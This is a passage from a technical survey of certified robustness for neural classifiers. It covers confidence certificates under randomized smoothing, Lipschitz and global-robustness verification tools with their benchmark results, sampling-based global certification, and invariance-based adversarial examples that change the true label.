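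### Certifying the confidence itself

A majority is a weak requirement when a system acts only on high scores. Replacing one half with another threshold c in the last step of the half-space argument gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(v) − Φ⁻¹(c)). With v = 0.99, c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the winning class keeps at least 90% of the votes up to a distance of 0.52. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with thresholds far below one half to certify that a safety filter will keep flagging an input as unsafe.

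These are still guarantees about votes. To certify a softmax score, Kumar and colleagues average the base classifier's scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest average score, and they look for a radius within which this average stays above a chosen level.

The naive bound replaces the vote share with the average score. If the average score at x is e, then after a move of t it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − t/σ). The worst case is again a half-space, with a score of 1 behind the boundary and 0 in front of it. The bound is unnecessarily pessimistic because the sampled scores usually show that the base classifier is very different from this worst case.

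Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gives every noisy copy a score of 0.55. The average stays at 0.55 after any move, so the true radius for keeping it above one half is infinite. The naive bound must also hold for a base classifier that gives a score of 1 to 55% of the copies and 0 to the rest, so it certifies a radius of only 0.13σ.

Their better bound uses the whole distribution of scores. They choose several score levels and apply the half-space argument separately to the share of copies that reach each level. The average score is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the gap between its level and the one below, so adding the separate bounds with the same multipliers gives a bound on the average.

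Suppose 60% of the copies have a score of 0.95, 39% have 0.80 and 1% have 0, so the average is 0.882. Let σ = 0.5 and let the adversary move the input by 0.25.

| Score level | Share of copies reaching it at x | Share after the move, at least | Step from the level below | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.80 | 0.773 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.403 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

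The average score after the move is therefore at least 0.833. The naive bound gives 0.753.

The new bound is the best possible given only the shares at the chosen levels. In practice, sampling weakens it the most, because the estimated shares all need an error margin. With 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, this margin is 0.6 percentage points. In the example with constant scores of 0.55, the margin reduces the radius from infinity to about 1.17σ, which is still roughly ten times the naive result.

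On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distribution-based bound certified considerably more images than the naive bound, for instance at a radius of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee calibration, so predictions with a certified score of 0.9 may be wrong far more often than one time in ten.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Both approaches have improved a good deal since 2019. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the state of the art for ℓ₂ perturbations.

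The results below are for the largest *LipNeXt* networks in each test. The training data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, included images generated by a diffusion model. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data set | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
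| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the full ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. A second network of the same size, trained for larger perturbations, reached 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network.

Smoothing now certifies many more ImageNet images at a radius of 1, largely because base classifiers have improved. In current versions, a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The remaining difficulty is choosing σ, since a larger σ allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy.

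Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each input. The usual proof fails if σ differs between x and a nearby point, because the votes at the two points then come from clouds of different widths and the formula for a shifted cloud no longer applies. Sun and colleagues prove that σ only needs to be constant within the certified ball. They train a second network to choose σ from a short list and apply smoothing to that network as well, which certifies a radius within which the choice of σ can't change. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the usual one for the class, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add up.

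The table shows their certified accuracies on ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies and a total failure probability of 0.001. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts σ to the input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
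| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 does slightly better than Sun and colleagues' classifier at every radius in the table up to 1.5. Sun and colleagues emphasise their improvement over Multiscale, which is largest at radius 1. The fixed-σ classifier drops to zero at radius 2 because of the sampling ceiling, as 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6. Adapting σ is therefore worthwhile for someone who needs one classifier to certify both small and large radii, but someone who cares about only one radius can do as well or better by choosing a fixed σ for it.

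The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2. Smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.25 certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1 or beyond.

At radius 1 on ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier in the table certifies 52.4% of images, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019 and 22.4% for *LipNeXt*. The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10, where *LipNeXt* certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42 and the smoothed classifier certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5. The Lipschitz certificates hold with certainty and require one run of the network. Sun and colleagues measured the time for smoothing with 10,000 copies on CIFAR-10, using one graphics processor. It took 14 seconds per image with a fixed σ and 23 seconds with their own method.

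All these radii are in the ℓ₂ norm, and they shrink considerably when converted to ℓ∞. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by up to 2/255 moves the image an ℓ₂ distance of up to 0.43, and changing them by up to 8/255 moves it up to 1.74. ℓ₂ certificates remain competitive for changes of 2/255. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5 covers any ℓ∞ change of that size, and the best ℓ∞ method listed in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reaches 62.7%. For changes of 8/255, ℓ₂ certificates are far weaker. Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies 8.8% at radius 1.75, while interval bound propagation certifies 35.3% directly in ℓ∞.

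## Guarantees that cover every confident input

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so it doesn't show whether the classifier is robust at the next input, which may not be certifiable. A property that holds for all inputs would resolve this before deployment, but that property can't simply be local robustness at every input.

A classifier that is locally robust with radius δ at every input must give every input the same class. Any two inputs a and b can be joined by a straight line divided into steps no longer than δ. Each step ends within δ of where it began, so the prediction stays the same all the way from a to b. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 32 steps are enough to get from any image to any other.

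The argument needs a chain of small steps between any two inputs, which exists whenever the input space is connected. Records with categorical entries can lack such a chain. If changing a person's recorded gender counts as a distance of 1 and δ is smaller than 1, no series of small steps leads from one value to the other. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier verifiers that relied on such gaps. They compared only inputs with the same categories, so they still required a single class within each group of such inputs.

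For continuous inputs, the guarantee is achievable if it covers only inputs above a confidence threshold. Confidence is at most 0.5 at the decision boundary, because the two highest logits are equal there. If confidence rises slowly enough on both sides of the boundary, every input above the threshold is farther than δ from it, so no perturbation of size δ or less can change the predicted class.

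### One confident input or two

Athavale and colleagues define the property for pairs of inputs. For all x and x′ at most δ apart, if the confidence at x is above p, the predictions at x and x′ must be the same. The definition is asymmetric because x′ can have any confidence.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that this is often stricter than necessary. In their example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with confidence 0.95, and changing a few pixels makes it a cat with confidence 0.60. If the system rejects every prediction with confidence below 0.80, nobody will act on the cat prediction. Their symmetric form therefore requires equal predictions only when the confidence is above p at both x and x′.

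The asymmetric form implies the symmetric one at the same p and δ, because it applies the same requirement to more pairs. The converse is false, as the running example shows. The model assigns class + the probability sigmoid(4x), so its confidence is above 0.881 exactly when |x| > 0.5. Two such inputs with different predictions are more than 1 apart, so the symmetric form holds for δ = 0.8. But the model predicts + at 0.6 with confidence 0.917 and − at −0.2 with confidence 0.690. These inputs are 0.8 apart, so they violate the asymmetric form. Athavale and colleagues prove that the converse is false with a rescaled version of this model.

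The asymmetric form at half the radius also implies the symmetric form at the full radius. Suppose two confident inputs with different predictions were at most δ apart. Their midpoint would be within δ/2 of both, so the asymmetric form would require the classifier to assign it both classes, which is impossible. This argument assumes that the midpoint is a valid input, which is true when each coordinate can take any value in an interval.

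Which form a system needs depends on how it handles low-confidence inputs. Suppose that a clinic accepts predictions with confidence above p and sends all other scans to a doctor, and that an adversary can alter each scan by up to δ. If the clinic receives a confident prediction of "benign", the asymmetric form guarantees that the network would also have predicted "benign" for the unaltered scan. Under the symmetric form, the network might have classified the unaltered scan as malignant with low confidence, and the clinic would have sent it to a doctor. The symmetric form therefore stops an adversary from replacing one accepted answer with another, but not from getting a wrong answer accepted for a scan that originally had low confidence. Neither form guarantees that a prediction is correct, and both allow an adversary to force a referral by lowering the confidence.

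### A threshold from the Lipschitz constant

A known Lipschitz constant L gives the asymmetric form. An input with confidence p is at least ln(p/(1 − p))/L from the decision boundary, which equals δ when p = sigmoid(Lδ). With L = 10 and δ = 0.5, every input with confidence above sigmoid(5) = 0.993 is locally robust. For the symmetric form, the midpoint argument halves the required distance to δ/2, so a threshold of sigmoid(2.5) = 0.924 is enough.

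| Lδ | Threshold, asymmetric form | Threshold, symmetric form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.924 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

These thresholds apply to networks of any size and require no search over inputs. They are useless for ordinary networks because the available upper bound on L is often enormous. Even in networks with a small L, few predictions may reach the threshold. The earlier ten-class example with a certified radius of 108/255 had a confidence of only 0.17, while the formula based on confidence covers only predictions above 0.645. A threshold on the logit margin itself would cover every prediction with a margin of at least the required 0.60.

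Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build such a margin threshold into the network as an extra class that means "abstain". This class's logit is the largest rival logit plus Lδ, where Lδ is the most that a rival could gain on the predicted class within the ball. The network returns an ordinary class only if that class's logit exceeds the abstention logit. In the running example with δ = 0.5, the rival's logit at a positive x is −2x, so the abstention logit is 2 − 2x. This exceeds the predicted class's logit, 2x, whenever x is below 0.5. The network therefore abstains between −0.5 and 0.5, and every prediction it returns is locally robust.

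Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust if two inputs at most δ apart never get different classes unless the network abstains on at least one of them. This is the symmetric form with "does not abstain" in place of "is confident". By the midpoint argument, computing the abstention logit with δ/2 is enough to guarantee this.

A network that always abstains satisfies the definition, so training has to discourage abstention. Leino and colleagues treat abstention as a class that is never the right answer. A steep network has a large L and abstains more often, so training with this loss also reduces L. On MNIST, their network was correct and certifiably robust on 63% of test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.58.

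They also answer Hein and Andriushchenko's objection that a global constant gives an unnecessarily small certified radius wherever the network is flatter than at its steepest point. Suppose local constants certify a finite set of points at radius δ. Any two of these points with different predictions are more than 2δ apart, because otherwise their midpoint would have to be assigned both classes. A new decision boundary can therefore lie halfway between the differently classified points, with a logit margin that grows at a constant rate with distance from the boundary. The new classifier makes the same predictions on the set, and its global constant certifies every point in the set at radius δ. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists. Training may not produce it, and the computed bound on the global constant L may be much larger than the true value.

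### When the computed L is too small

The certificates are valid only if the bound on L is at least as large as L, and they get weaker as the bound grows. Leino and colleagues compute the bound by multiplying the layers' norms together, and they compute each norm with the power method. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's weight matrix W and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and then measures how much the layer stretches it.

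A layer stretches no vector by more than its norm, so in exact arithmetic every estimate is either correct or too low. Suppose a layer doubles lengths in one direction and preserves them in another, and the starting vector's component in the first direction is a thousandth of its component in the second. After three rounds the estimate is 1.006, although the norm is 2. A certifier that stopped there would report radii almost twice as large as they should be, and an attacker could change predictions it had certified. After ten rounds the estimate is correct to several decimal places, but running a fixed number of rounds doesn't guarantee that the number is large enough.

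A different calculation gives an upper bound that approaches the norm as k grows. It raises WᵀW to the k-th power, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the 2k-th root of the result. In the example, k = 4 gives 2.000002. Rounding errors can still make a computed bound slightly too low, so a mathematical proof of a certificate doesn't by itself establish that the program computing it is sound.

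### Searching for a violation with two copies

For networks without a useful L, a verifier can search for a pair of inputs that violates the property. Athavale and colleagues did this in 2024 with Marabou, an existing program for verifying neural networks. They give it two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, and require the two inputs to be at most δ apart in every coordinate. Marabou then looks for a pair where the first copy is confident and the two predictions differ. If it proves that no such pair exists, the asymmetric form holds.

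Marabou handles only piecewise-linear functions, and softmax isn't one. Athavale and colleagues therefore replace the confidence with a lower bound, sigmoid(m − ln(n − 1)), where n is the number of classes and m is the logit margin. The confidence equals this bound when all the other classes are tied. It is at most sigmoid(m), which it approaches when one other class has nearly all the remaining probability. They approximate the sigmoid in the lower bound with 35 straight segments, which adds an error of at most 0.005.

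With n classes, the gap between the two bounds can be as large as (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)². This maximum is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.50 for ten. To prove the property at a threshold p, the verifier has to check it at a threshold lower by this amount. The soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to be above one half, so no threshold is usable with ten classes.

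This allowance is far larger than necessary at high confidence. With five classes and a true confidence of 0.99, the other four classes share a probability of 0.01, so the lower bound is at least 0.961. Ignoring the segments' error, checking a threshold of 0.96 would be enough, but the uniform allowance lowers the threshold to about 0.65.

A network that satisfies the property at one confidence threshold also satisfies it at every higher one, so binary search can find the lowest threshold at which the property holds. Athavale and colleagues trained small networks, with up to 50 neurons, on four public data sets of personal records. The network trained on German Credit classified loan applicants as good or bad risks with 71% accuracy. The search took 45 seconds and gave a threshold of 0.75, to the nearest 0.05.

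For the other three data sets, they report that the networks are robust at every confidence above 0.5. This is less impressive than it sounds because two of the three networks have only two classes, and the confidence of a two-class prediction is always at least 0.5. For those two networks, the result therefore covers every input except exact ties. By the argument about small steps, their predictions can't change unless a categorical entry changes. One of the two predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Its accuracy is 94%, which a network that always answered "pass" would also reach if 94% of the students passed.

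The same method can check fairness if the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute instead of by a small distance. COMPAS is a data set used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. For a three-class network trained on it, the verifier took almost three hours to prove that changing the recorded ethnicity never changes a prediction made with confidence above 0.999. It also found a person whose prediction, made with confidence 0.969, did change. Because of the error in its softmax approximation, the verifier cannot determine whether predictions with confidence between these two values can change.

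### Margins in place of confidence

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) avoids softmax by putting the threshold on the logit margin. Its tool, VHAGaR, also compares two copies of a network. It looks for the lowest margin above which no input of a given class can change to another given class. An optimisation program bounds this margin from both sides. Any input that does change class gives a lower bound, and a proof that no input above some margin can change gives an upper bound.

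VHAGaR uses two shortcuts. It first works out how corresponding neurons in the two copies must be related. For instance, if the perturbation only darkens pixels, each pixel in the second copy is at most as bright as in the first, and a similar relation then holds for some neurons. It also runs an attack that searches for inputs that have a large margin but whose classification a perturbation can still change, which gives the optimiser a good lower limit to start from.

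The table gives results for ℓ∞ perturbations, averaged over pairs of classes. All margins are percentages of the largest margin any input can reach. The last column gives the largest margin at which a search around each of 70,000 images from the data set found a change of class.

| Network | Neurons | δ | Lowest safe margin | Largest margin of an image in the data set | Largest margin with a change found near the data |
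|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 26% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 42% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 12% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 18% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 16% |

At δ = 0.1, the lowest safe margin of both MNIST networks is on average larger than any margin in the data set. The guarantee is correct but covers hardly any real image. It must hold for every possible grid of pixels, including meaningless noise, and the inputs that set the threshold are mostly noise. Near real images, the search found changes in the prediction only at much smaller margins, though it may have missed some. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that one could restrict the property to meaningful images,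 but that nobody has a formal description of them.

The largest network also shows why a threshold on the margin can be more useful than one on confidence. Its largest possible margin is about 147, and the lowest safe margin is 25% of that, or about 37. At a margin of 37, confidence is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. Some inputs with margins close to 37 change class within δ = 0.05, so no confidence threshold that a 32-bit program could apply would be safe for this network. The margin threshold still separates safe inputs from unsafe ones, and 25% is well within the range of margins that real images have.

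VHAGaR took five minutes on this network, but nearly its full three-hour limit on both 550-neuron networks at δ = 0.05. Marabou, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted to the same task, usually ran for the full three hours. Its upper bounds exceeded the largest possible margin, so they guaranteed nothing.

The safe margin also varies a lot with the kind of perturbation. For the 2,077-neuron network, blacking out a small square in one corner of the image required a margin of 2%, but shifting the image by one to three pixels in each direction required 99%. Almost no prediction of this network is therefore safe from a small shift, even though people barely notice one.

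### Tracking the difference between two runs

TwoSafe, a tool Athavale and colleagues introduced in 2026, can verify larger networks because it calculates how much two runs of the network can differ. It represents a set of inputs as a zonotope, which consists of a centre and a list of directions, each with a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another. If a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, the resulting set is generally not a zonotope, so TwoSafe approximates it with one and adds a direction large enough to cover the error.

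TwoSafe uses a third zonotope to track the difference between the two runs, because following the two inputs separately would lose most of the information that they are close. In one small example, a ReLU adds an error of up to 0.5 to each run, so subtracting the two results gives a difference anywhere between −1 and 1, even if the inputs are identical. The third zonotope keeps the difference at exactly zero in that case.

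The encoding must cover every pair of inputs at most δ apart and no other pairs. Athavale and colleagues achieve this by giving the two inputs one shared coefficient and one separate coefficient each. If a coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, both inputs start at 0.5, move together by up to 0.45 in either direction, and then each move separately by up to 0.05. They are therefore never more than 0.1 apart, but they can still reach pairs at the edge of the range, such as 0 and 0.1.

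After the last layer, the tool solves a linear program for each pair of different classes j and k. This checks whether the zonotopes contain a case where j leads all other classes by ln(p/(1 − p)) in the first run and k does so in the second. For the asymmetric form, the required lead in the second run is zero. If no pair of classes has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool looks for a real violation or splits the set into smaller ones. It splits the range of a coefficient rather than an input, because splitting an input's range would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the cut.

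A lead of ln(p/(1 − p)) is necessary for confidence p but not sufficient when there are more than two classes. With five classes and p = 0.9, the check also includes some outputs with confidence as low as 0.69. A successful proof is still valid, but the check may fail to prove the property for some networks that have it.

Athavale and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 with a time limit of two hours. The table shows the lowest threshold at which their proof succeeded for each network.

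| Network | ReLU units | Inputs | δ | Asymmetric form | Symmetric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Particle classification at CERN | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

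The 2024 verifier handled only the first of these networks. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported violations that were not real.

The most convincing case is the activity recognition network, which identifies what a person is doing from wearable sensors. The guarantee covers the full range of all 561 inputs, and the tool found actual inputs with confidence above the thresholds. Its training penalised large weights, which makes verification easier, so a network of the same size trained without that penalty might be harder to verify. The collision avoidance result covers only a narrow interval for three of the five inputs, and the tool found no input in that region with the required confidence. If none exists, the property holds trivially.

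The table's results for the two forms differ less than they may appear to, because failing to prove the asymmetric form doesn't show that it is false. For activity recognition with δ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, the asymmetric check ran out of memory, but the symmetric check found a real violation, which also refutes the asymmetric form. The asymmetric proof at δ = 0.001 and the same threshold implies the symmetric form at δ = 0.002, by the midpoint argument.

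### Almost every confident data point

Networks that classify photographs are far too large for these verifiers. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) weakens the guarantee so that it applies to a network of any size. The paper allows a small share of the confident data points to lack robustness and estimates this share from a random sample.

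The method plots each data point on a plane using two numbers, its distance to the nearest input with a different prediction and the classifier's confidence at that point. For a given δ and p, the failures are the points with a distance below δ and a confidence of at least p, which fill one corner of the plane. If a large enough sample has no points in that corner, failures are probably rare in the distribution the sample came from.

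For a single δ and p chosen in advance, if the corner had a probability of 1% or more, a sample of 459 points would miss it with probability below 1%. Blohm and colleagues want a statement that holds for all values of δ and p at once, so that they can choose them after seeing the sample. They call a sample a net if it has at least one point in every corner whose probability is at least β (they write ε for β). If the sample is a net, any corner without a sample point has a probability below β.

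The sample size needed depends on how varied the corners are, which statisticians measure with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points from which the corners can pick out every possible subset. For these corners it is 2. They can pick out every subset of two suitably placed points, but with three points they always miss at least one subset, because any corner that contains both the point with the largest distance and the point with the lowest confidence also contains all the others.

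With VC dimension d, a sample of s points is a net with probability at least 1 − α if

s ≥ (2/(β ln 2)) × (ln(1/α) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sβ/8))).

Since s appears on both sides, one has to solve for it numerically. For β = α = 1% and d = 2, the smallest solution is 6,824, about 15 times the 459 points needed for one fixed corner. The solution doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the design of the network.

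A single sample of points gives a curve of radius against confidence. At each confidence level p, the largest radius with an empty corner is the smallest distance among the sampled points with confidence p or more. When a new data point arrives with confidence p, the curve gives its probable radius. But one fragile point with very high confidence lowers the curve for every p up to its own confidence. Counting the failures in the sample avoids this sensitivity when δ and p are fixed in advance.

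So far the bound covers the share of all data points that are both confident and fragile. The share of confident points that are fragile is this number divided by the probability that the network is confident, so bounding it also requires a lower bound on that probability, which the same sample provides. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on estimated distributions, there is a 99% probability that the true share of confident points is at most 1.8 percentage points below the observed share for all p at once.

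| Share of the sample with confidence p or more | Guaranteed share in the distribution | Limit on fragile points among confident ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.2% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 12.3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | no useful limit |

Both statements hold together with probability at least 98%. The limit is weakest for the highest thresholds, where few points qualify.

The method must measure the distance from each sampled point to the nearest input with a different prediction. If a verifier reports too small a distance, the guarantee still holds. But a verifier that takes 1,000 seconds per image would need 79 days to process 6,824 images on one machine. Blohm and colleagues therefore also allow attacks, which are much faster and work on large networks. An attack finds a nearby input with a different prediction, but it may not find the nearest one, so the distance it reports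 can be too large. The guarantee then covers only how often this attack succeeds. The 300-image experiment of Wu and colleagues had the same weakness. A certificate based on L requires only one run of the network per image and never overstates the distance if L is valid.

Blohm and colleagues report that their method describes robustness better than earlier sampling methods and can handle larger networks than formal verifiers. Its weaker guarantee applies only to inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the sample, and an altered input isn't such a draw. Suppose that a network calls a scan malignant with low confidence, and an adversary changes the scan by at most δ so that the network confidently calls it benign. The asymmetric form rules this out for every scan. The method of Blohm and colleagues doesn't count such a scan as a failure, however many there are, because the network's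 confidence on the original scan is low.

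## When the true label changes and the prediction does not

Every worst-case loss so far compares the model's output at a perturbed input x′ with the label of the original data point x. This makes sense only if x′ belongs to the same class as x. If a perturbation turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, the loss is high for a network that correctly answers "5" and low for one that still answers "3".

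Where the premise fails, a low worst-case loss therefore guarantees confident mistakes. Suppose that a share s of data points have an input within δ whose true label differs from their own. By Markov's inequality, the model gives the original label a probability above p everywhere within δ for all but at most a share ε/(−ln p) of data points. So for at least a share s − ε/(−ln p) of data points, the model gives a wrong class a probability above p somewhere within δ. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this lower bound is 11% of data points when ε = 0.02 and 21% when ε = 0.01.

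Wu and colleagues' bound still holds in this situation because it concerns the original labels. But it no longer limits how often a confident prediction at a perturbed input is wrong about that input's true label.

### Three ways to count an error

Diochnos and colleagues call a failure of stability "prediction change", a failure to agree with the original label "corrupted instance", and a failure to be correct throughout the ball "error region". Gourdeau and colleagues call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball".

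A small example shows how all three differ. The inputs are strings of bits. In the data, the first four bits are all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. The true label is the first bit, and the adversary may flip any one bit. The table gives the share of data points at which the adversary succeeds.

| Classifier | Prediction changes | Prediction differs from the original label | Prediction differs from the altered input's true label |
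|---|---|---|---|
| First bit (the true rule) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Majority of bits 2, 3 and 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The majority rule is right on all unaltered data, and flipping one bit of a data point never changes its answer, so a certificate of radius 1 is valid at every data point. But flipping the first bit changes the true label, so the majority rule is then wrong. The true rule never makes a mistake, yet it gets the worst possible score under the two definitions that researchers can evaluate with ordinary test data.

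More data of the same kind would not help a learner choose between these rules. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for a case where two bits always agree and the true label is one of them, picked at random. Flipping either bit produces an input on which the two candidate rules disagree, so any classifier is wrong there under one of them. On average, the adversary succeeds on at least half the data, however large the training set. To do better, a learner needs assumptions about the data or a way to get labels for inputs it chooses.

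Both groups prefer the error-region definition, but most research uses the original-label definition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the original-label definition relies on a strong assumption, such as a margin between the classes. When the radius is large enough to cover every input, the best classifier under that definition is constant, while the best classifier under the error-region definition is still the true rule.

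Diochnos and colleagues show that a standard learning algorithm can produce a list much longer than the true one, as in the earlier example of rules that require every listed bit to equal 1. For strings of 100 bits, the algorithm starts with every bit on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a positive example. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million is positive. A sample of 7,232 strings then usually contains no positive example, so the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The learned rule has an error rate of about one in a million. Changing its prediction takes about 50 bit flips on average, but reaching a string it gets wrong takes only about 10.

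### Perturbations that change what people see

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple image classifier with the same problem. It rounds every pixel of an MNIST digit to black or white before classifying the picture. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so changing each one by a little less than 0.5 rarely alters the rounded picture. But changes of that size can add grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4, and the rounding erases those strokes.

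They call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. It has a new true label, but the model's prediction stays the same. To measure how often such inputs exist within the radii that researchers use, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built them for MNIST without consulting any classifier. Their ℓ∞ method has three steps:

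1. Take a test image, and make many versions of the training images of other digits by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to six pixels, and shearing and resizing them.
2. Pick the version closest to the test image, among target digits that tend to give convincing results (for a 1, a 7 or a 4).
3. Move each pixel of the test image towards that version by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

A second method changes as few pixels as possible but can change each one by any amount. It groups the differing pixels into clusters and keeps only the clusters needed to change the digit. Its successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test images by hand, using a program that enforced the ℓ∞ limit.

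Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Change to the image | Share of images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

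These figures are lower limits, because a label-changing perturbation may exist even when an attempt to find one fails. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at radius 0.3, where the premise already fails for about a quarter of the images.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified network, which provably keeps the correct original label everywhere within 0.4 for 87% of the MNIST test images. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, it predicted the original label 96 times but agreed with the people only 63 times. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

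The proof is valid because it establishes agreement with the original label, and the network's predictions did match that label. But the 50 images were a random sample, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that at least three quarters of all test images have an input within 0.4 that people would say the network gets wrong.

Training for robustness may make this kind of error more common. On the automatically generated examples whose label had changed, Tramèr and colleagues found that an ordinary network matched the human labels more often than any of the five robust models they tested. At radius 0.4, the ordinary network matched them on 51% of the images, a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3 on 16%, and Binary-ABS on 8%. Binary-ABS is a defence that had kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks of size 0.4. In a separate test, networks trained at larger radii matched the human labels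 less often.

The comparison with the ordinary network uses few images, 21 at radius 0.3 and 37 at radius 0.4, and it may depend on which ordinary network is chosen. In the earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the ordinary network agreed with people on none of the changed images at radius 0.3, the same as most of the robust models. On the examples that changed few pixels, one robust model did slightly better than the ordinary network, 58% to 54%.

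### Why no single radius works

The label-change distance of x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true label. For example, a picture x might have a label-change distance of 0.3, while brightening it by 0.5 leaves its true label the same. A network that is robust at x only within a radius below 0.3 may still misclassify the brighter picture. If the radius is above 0.3 and the network classifies x correctly, it must misclassify the picture whose true label was changed by the perturbation of size 0.3.

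Tramèr and colleagues show that this conflict arises whenever some input with a different label is closer to x than some input with the same label. A distance measure that always avoids this conflict would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image.

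The argument shows that training a network to keep its prediction constant within a fixed norm ball can't rule out both mistakes. A classifier can still avoid both, since the true rule does.

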